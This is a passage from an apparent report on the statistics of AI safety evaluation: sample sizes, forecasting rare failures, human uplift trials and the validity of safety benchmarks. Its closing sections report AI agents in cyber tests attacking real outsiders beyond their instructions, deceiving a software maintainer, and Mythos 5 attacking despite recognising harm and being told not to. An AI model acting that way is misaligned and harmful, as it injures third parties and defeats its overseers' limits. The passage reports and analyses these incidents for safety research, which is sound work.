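| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | Under 0.01% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
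| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 100 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 10 | 299,572 |

Kaur examined eight test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 questions. Seven were large enough for a run with no failures to rule out a failure rate above 1%, but none could rule out a rate above 0.1%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are useful for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The failure rate a developer needs to rule out depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.

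### Too few samples or the wrong population

All these bounds apply to the population that the tests came from. Write p̂ for the failure rate in the test, p_test for the true rate in the population that testers sampled, and p_use for the true rate in actual use. The gap between the test result and actual use has two parts:

p_use − p̂ = (p_test − p̂) + (p_use − p_test)

The first part is sampling error, which tends to shrink as the number of trials grows. The second is the difference between the two populations, which doesn't depend on the number of trials.

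Suppose a hospital tests a medical assistant on 10,000 questions about adult patients and finds no dangerous errors. The rule of three bounds the error rate for such questions at 0.03%. Another 90,000 tests with no dangerous errors would lower the bound to 0.003%. If the hospital then uses the assistant on a children's ward, where safe doses differ, neither result bounds the error rate there. The hospital would need evidence that the assistant handles both kinds of question equally well.

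Kaur compared prompts from two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, which shows that they don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the difference between populations by testing new models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they compared the rates they had forecast with those in actual use.

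Across 60 comparisons from three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecast was closer to the actual rate than that assumption was for eight.

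The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they repeated the simulation using users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Most of the largest errors remained, so the main problem was a mismatch between the simulation and the real product, not a change in what users asked. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

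The relevant population therefore includes both users' requests and the software and tools around the model. Running more conversations through the same flawed simulation would have made OpenAI's forecast more precise without correcting its error.

Sampling error also remains even when the tested conversations come from the right population. Researchers who audited about 700,000 real conversations could expect to detect new kinds of misalignment only if they occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies. This threshold was higher than the 0.0004% given by the rule of three because the researchers assumed they would notice a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for several new kinds at once. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

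### When 500 tests are worth fewer than 150

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ also assumes that trials are independent, but test prompts often come in families. A team might write 20 templates and produce 25 variations of each. If the model refuses one variation, it will probably refuse the others, so the 500 results contain less information than 500 unrelated ones. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

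effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces the 500 prompts to the equivalent of about 147 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 2% instead of 0.6%. If ρ is 1, each family counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, so the 500 prompts are equivalent to only 20 independent ones.

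*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found groups of similar prompts in every benchmark it examined. Similar wording doesn't prove that a model will fail on those prompts together, but it is a good reason to check before treating them as independent.

Items written by one team share that team's assumptions and style, so another team's items could produce different results. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that when all the items in a category come from one source, no analysis of that sample can estimate the variation between sources. A few hundred items from several independent teams may therefore be better evidence about new tasks than thousands from one.

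Repeated runs of one task similarly can't show how often a model fails on other tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer tasks. The model fully succeeded in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks and in none on the other six. Someone who chose one of the 42 reliable tasks and ran it 250 times might see no failures, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate. That bound would apply only to the chosen task, and the model never fully succeeded on 12% of the 50 tasks.

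With T tasks chosen at random and R runs of each, the uncertainty in the average success rate is:

variance = V_tasks/T + V_runs/(T × R)

V_tasks measures how much the success rate varies between tasks, and V_runs measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Increasing R reduces only the V_runs term. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also distinguishes the scenario, such as a particular set of tools and rules, from the tasks within it. Results on many tasks from one scenario may still be poor predictors of results in another.

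An expert who sends a model 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run only one independent trial, but that trial may provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an expert's campaign draws harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds no harmful behaviour is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. About 4,400 fixed prompts with no failures would provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

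To estimate the 90%, testers have to run the campaign on models they know are dangerous. Kaur says developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a campaign with no failures reflects a safe model or an ineffective expert.

### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful discards useful information. Two requests may both receive harmless answers even if the model would answer one harmfully once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses each request's chance of producing a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability, to forecast failures in a much larger set of requests.

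The method starts by estimating this probability for every request in the test, either from repeated answers or from the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. It then uses the ten highest values to estimate how quickly the maximum grows as the number of requests increases. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, the forecast assumes roughly that:

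−log₁₀ Q(n) = A × n^(−c)

A and c are constants that the researchers estimate from the test. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies the left-hand side by the same fraction.

For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The left-hand side has fallen from 3 to 2, so the next two tenfold increases in the number of requests should reduce it to 1.33 and then 0.89. That means about one request in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability above about 4.6%, and one in 100,000 above about 13%. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem in a large deployment even if every answer in its small test was harmless.

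Extrapolating from a test to later requests requires both sets of requests to come from the same population. The test must also be large enough to show how the highest probabilities of failure behave, and that pattern must continue beyond the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, gives reasons to expect such a pattern under fairly general conditions, but it can't guarantee that a particular test is large enough to show it.

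Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the probabilities, were too low 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, they got within a factor of ten in 86% of the misuse forecasts.

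A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a release decision, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, but many of the probabilities were tiny. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could convey the same information in many other ways.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, addresses that weakness by estimating the probability of any answer that an automated judge classifies as harmful. The method alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer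 samples than ordinary testing and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

The same study shows that testing one answer per request can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took a single answer to each. When they took 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobia also raised another model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

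Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst results among the other 70%, with good accuracy. Both groups came from the same collection, so the test doesn't show whether the forecasts would stay accurate if the population of requests changed. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering.

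Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for failures in stages, which doesn't require the model's weights. They might keep the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generate similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat. A behaviour reached after three stages has an estimated probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced extremely long answers. But a mathematical procedure generated the prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

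Developers could reduce the population problem by continuing to forecast after release, when they can use real requests. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities as a warning of how close a model is to a failure. Attackers may still change their requests in response to the model, a case the researchers didn't test.

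## What do trials with people add to tests of the model alone?

Counting a model's harmful or correct answers does not measure what people do with them. Instructions for making a weapon cause harm only if someone follows them successfully, and correct medical advice does not help a patient who ignores it. For a model's knowledge to have an effect, the user usually has to ask a sensible question, supply the relevant facts, tell good advice from bad, and act on the good advice.

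Imagine a medical chatbot that names the right condition 95% of the time if it has all the relevant facts, and never without them. If patients supply the facts in 60% of cases and accept a correct answer 60% of the time, the share who end up with the right condition is:

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34

A perfect chatbot would raise this only to 36%. A test of the model alone, in which the testers write out all the facts, would measure the 95% but not the other two figures.

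An uplift trial measures how access to a model affects people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly choose which participants may use the model, then compare how well the two groups do the same task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

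### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Trials with people matter most in biology, where thresholds such as Anthropic's depend on how much a model helps people with little training. Models do very well on written biology tests. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

People with no expertise can use some of this knowledge in written plans. The UK's AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with leading models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7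 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with a model, which is 2.7 times as high.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar effect with 57 novices and eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is also an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1% and experts without them 22.2%.

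The models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. All participants had received the published paper that the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to find the right source, which is something models do well. An omission in the participants' instructions and some refusals by models also affected the task.

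*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had equipment and materials but no instruction. The researchers assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

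Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

| Trial | What participants had to do | Effect of access to models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Write a feasible protocol | Odds of success 4.7 times as high | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer questions and do computer tasks | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high | 2.63 to 6.87 |
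| Hong and colleagues | Complete three core tasks in a laboratory | Chance of success 0.79 times as high | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The participants, tasks and measures differ, so the table can't show exactly how much of the effect is lost between written tasks and laboratory work. But a developer who had only the first two results would probably have expected a much larger effect in the third, as many specialists did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 17 virologists and 30 people with strong forecasting records, to predict the laboratory results. The median prediction was a 27% success rate with models and 12% without. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%.

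### How narrow is the null result?

The laboratory trial found no significant difference between people with and without models, but it could have missed a large effect. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about three quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and three more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio of its success rate to the other group's from 0.79 to about 1.4. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

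Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Most people managed one core task, growing cells. On that task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical one 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. They chose this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

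Participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. All had four hours of training in using them, but 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In contrast, the AI Security Institute reports that novices in its own laboratory studies succeeded more often when they interacted more with the model. Neither result shows whether heavier use helps, because people may ask more questions either when they are doing well or when they are stuck.

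The models also made mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task. Before starting any practical work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

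But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a combination that could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). The reanalysis can't show whether the others would have failed at the practical work anyway. It also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

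The result therefore applies to a small group of novices who had eight weeks and the models of mid-2025. It doesn't cover experienced biologists, and it is weak evidence about the models that developers are now deciding whether to release. The trial also didn't test whether novices could obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Participants did the tasks separately, so Hong and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about a whole project.

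*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns developers against assuming that newer models won't help novices because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing laboratory work. It argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But fewer than one in ten participants in each group completed all three core tasks, so inexperience, or too little time to overcome it, still stopped most of them.

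After learning the results, forecasters slightly lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected a repeat of the trial with 2026 models to find a success rate of only 7% in the group with models, though they made that forecast before the reanalysis appeared.

### Patients, students and doctors

In medicine, the worry is that a model will help less than its scores suggest. Many people already use chatbots for health information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had done so in the past year.

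The clearest evidence of a gap between how models perform alone and how they perform with users comes from a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public by Bean and colleagues (2026). *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, while participants using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A health service that relied on the first figure would have badly overestimated how often its patients would identify the right condition. To tell whether the models helped, we would also need to know how often people identify it without one.

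One likely reason is that a test scenario describes the illness clearly, whereas a patient may leave out an important symptom or play it down. Doctors draw out such details by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 cases. A model that waits for the user to volunteer the facts doesn't take a history, and a written scenario doesn't test whether it can.

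Naming a condition is also different from advising someone what to do about it. *CARE-Bench* cites another study in which researchers gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. It underestimated the urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies. A high score for diagnosis would have been a poor guide to these errors, which occurred even without real patients taking part.

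Some trials have found better results. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, half of whom could use a model. The students with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the other half. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, compared with none of those without one. Medical students know which details matter and can judge whether an answer is plausible, so their success doesn't contradict the public's difficulties.

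A model's bad advice can mislead even trained doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 doctors each made 16 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. Access to a model made them more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. A hospital would need to know both effects, because the average improvement could hide errors that the doctors wouldn't have made alone.

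The design of the software also matters. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an online trial offered to 5,960 American adults. The trial compared a plain chatbot with two agents that took people through steps to prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as similarly safe, but more comprehensive and better suited to the patient. More of the agents' users felt prepared and knew what to ask. This suggests that developers can close some of the gap by having the software lead the conversation. But every participant used some form of AI and was surveyed immediately afterwards, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone received better care than they would have without AI.

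### Testing the person, the model and both together

In January 2026, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, proposed that safety research should routinely measure how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm. They recommend testing people alone with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model alone, and people working with the model. If H, AI and HAI are the scores in these three conditions, they define:

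uplift = HAI / H

synergy = HAI / max(H, AI)

Uplift above 1 means the model helps people. Synergy above 1 means people and the model together do better than either would alone. Zhang and colleagues' results show why both measures can be useful. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% alone and 41.3% with models, while the models averaged 41.1% alone. Uplift was about 4, but synergy was almost exactly 1 because novices with models scored about the same as the models alone.

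On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. Synergy, the ratio of the two scores, was about 0.5, so the participants failed to use much of the model's ability. A hospital would have reason to redesign the software after such a result. It also matters to a developer worried about misuse, because the uplift measured in the trial could grow without any improvement in the model, as users learn to ask better questions or to trust the right answers. The model-alone score gives some idea of how much the uplift could grow in this way.

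Vaccaro and colleagues also want stricter standards for reassuring results. Most behavioural researchers worry mainly about reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but in safety research, missing a real effect can be worse. They recommend that researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and claim safety only if the results rule it out. By this standard, the laboratory trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not increase novices' success fivefold on those tasks, but not the claim that they did not double it.

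The uplift ratio is infinite if nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new capability, but a control group can also score zero by chance. If 2% of novices can do a task unaided, a group of 30 will contain no successes about 55% of the time. Researchers should therefore report the success rates along with the ratio.

Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that the ratio allows comparisons between tasks and fields because it has no units. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer tasks and laboratories. The biology trials support this warning, as a ratio of 4 on exam questions evidently doesn't mean what the same ratio would mean in laboratory work.

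The choice of comparison group can determine what a trial shows. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus, using either the company's model Beam or the open-weight Kimi K3. No one tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift". Comparing the two models can't establish that, because both might help. Reflection would need to compare them with a group that used neither model.

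Comparing a new model with one that is already public is useful because it shows how much the new model's release would add to the existing risk. But small increases can accumulate. If each of five successive models raised novices' success by 20% over the one before, their success would end up about 2.5 times as high (1.2⁵), yet small trials comparing each model with its predecessor might never find a significant difference.

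### Cost, delay and ethics

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. METR considers that comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, citing $2.9 million for one and an estimated $0.4 million for another. But developers can run a finished benchmark on each new model in hours or days, while a trial needs new participants each time. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

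Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with the same timing problem, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and gave half of its 157 participants access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three whole attacks, access raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for more technical participants. Most of the estimated effects on whole attacks were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

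A month before RAND published these results in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network with no human help. Once a model can do the whole activity alone, a trial with novices using older models is a poor guide to the risk, and tests of the model alone become more relevant again. Models reach this point sooner in cybersecurity than in biology, where a person or machine still has to do the physical work. Half of the participants with AI in the cyber trial also encountered refusals, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

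To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores. They would fit an equation to past trials, use it to estimate each new model's uplift, and run another trial if the estimate passes a set level. There aren't enough good trials to do this yet. Their review of public evaluations lists nine, four of which don't state how many people took part. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) announces a project to examine how well benchmark scores track real laboratory capabilities, which could supply some of the missing evidence.

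Even with unlimited money, trials of dangerous activities would have to use proxy tasks for ethical reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on similar safe tasks before relying on it to predict uplift on a dangerous one. This check helps, but nobody can observe whether the prediction holds for the dangerous task itself. A realistic trial may also teach participants some dangerous skills, and publishing its details could help others learn them.

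Medical researchers can test AI in real use, because the activity they want to study is legal and useful. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial of 9,347 real consultations. The researchers excluded another 254 because breaches of the trial's rules might have made the two groups less distinct. Keeping a control group away from AI will become harder as companies build it into search engines and other everyday software. The laboratory trial blocked such features, but four of its 76 internet-only participants still reported using AI occasionally.

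METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. If a trial shows more uplift than developers had inferred from the benchmarks, they can tighten their safeguards. METR points out that this works only if the developer can reverse its decision and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company that publishes a model's weights would therefore need the trial results before release.

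## Do safety benchmarks show how a model will behave outside them?

Uplift trials and hacking tests measure what a model can do or help people do. Developers also need to know its tendencies, such as how often it refuses harmful requests, cheats on tasks or goes beyond its instructions. Safety benchmarks report these tendencies as rates, which readers can easily mistake for fixed properties of the model.

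The extra tools, larger budgets and disabled safeguards that help testers find a model's best performance can make a test of its tendencies less like ordinary use. A model also has no single cheating rate. It may cheat rarely on easy tasks and often on impossible ones, so its overall rate depends on how often each situation arises:

rate in use = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each w is the share of use that falls into one kind of situation, and each r is the model's rate of misbehaviour in that kind of situation. A benchmark estimates r for the situations its makers chose. A claim about deployment also requires the weights w, the rates r for situations the benchmark left out, and a reason to think the model behaves the same way in real use as in tests.

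### What safety benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only risks that their makers had defined in advance, using fixed prompts or other set triggers. Another 33 searched for new versions of known risks, and two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. For example, a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model around its safeguards) might leave out manipulation that builds up over several messages.

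Most of the benchmarks (79%) relied on pass-or-fail rates, in which a rude remark and a recipe for poison count as equal failures. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues also show how much the weights matter. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, they multiplied the share of requests it didn't refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

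| Kind of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Yu and colleagues print about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which don't match their inputs. On the corrected figures, the model refuses sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones but lets through about six times as many. The calculation still assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts in the same category, and this is the inference that most needs evidence.

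### Is refusal a single tendency?

A refusal score is easier to generalise from if one underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests explains it. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for such a tendency in HELM Safety, a collection of five benchmarks that reports one average score. Four of the five seemed to measure refusal, but three of those were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, so they analysed the results of 81 models on 398 of its items. They counted an answer as a pass only when both language models judging it gave it a perfect safety score.

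If models differ only in their overall tendency to refuse, a single scale should be enough to predict which items each model passes. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest and compared how well they predicted the hidden results. The best one-scale version gave the correct outcome a typical probability of about 72%. A version with separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text raised this to 77%. The gain was modest but much larger than the variation between repeats of the analysis.

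An average over these items can therefore hide important differences between models. Suppose one model refuses every request except the 100 about copyright, and another refuses all the copyright requests but complies with 100 others. Both would score 75%, though the second might give instructions for cybercrime or chemical weapons.

Stewart and colleagues also found a few items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall scores behaved differently. Most of these differences disappeared when they compared models with similar scores on the relevant kind of request. This is consistent with the overall score mixing several tendencies, but it doesn't rule out real differences between the developers. The results apply to these 81 models, and a saturated benchmark may still separate weaker models.

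### One set of answers, five ways to mark them

A refusal rate also depends on what the scorer counts as harmful. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks that all base their categories of harm on AI companies' usage policies. They paired each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scorer (the judge model and its marking instructions) and tested all 25 combinations on 13 openly available models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same answers.

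ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer classed about 97% of the answers to its prompts as unsafe, while the other scorers classed roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% as unsafe. The benchmark's scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the scorer that gave the 12% figure requires specific harmful details. Either rule could be reasonable, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which one the testers used.

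In the study, changing the scorer affected a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under most combinations, so benchmarks like these can identify a model with almost no safeguards. Models in the middle changed rank much more, and one fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine of the 13 positions. A developer who claims that a new model is slightly safer than the last is usually making this less reliable kind of comparison.

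The benchmarks ranked models fairly consistently on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, where an answer's harmfulness depends more on context.

### When training improves the test score

Developers train models to behave well, and the training may resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its results on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour.

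Other training generalised to situations less like the training examples. One model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on the fictional test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting in a dilemma. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's explanation of how Claude should act and why.

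Two models could get the same excellent safety score for different reasons, and the score would be better evidence of how one will behave in new situations than of how the other will. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know how closely the training cases resembled the test and whether the model also improved on tests that its developers didn't train it for.

### Agents that went beyond their evaluations

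Most safety benchmarks score what a model writes in reply to a request. In 2026, several agents that were supposed to be solving hacking exercises took harmful actions against outsiders.

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking problems, when they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Jungco reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that the agent responsible also accessed four other public services. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. Based on retrospective tests, it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

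The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, partly by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no real-world harm from them.

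Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These fractions are a poor basis for forecasts because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which led agents to believe wrongly that they couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to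 leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

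### Saying that an attack is harmful and doing it anyway

A high refusal score presumably shows that a model recognises attacks as harmful, but it is evidence that such incidents are unlikely only if the model also tends to avoid harm it recognises. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this link in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by recreating AISI's incident in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about the situation.

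Given about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run, even when it had all 16 pieces of evidence. After they put an explicit instruction not to attack in the model's notes, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

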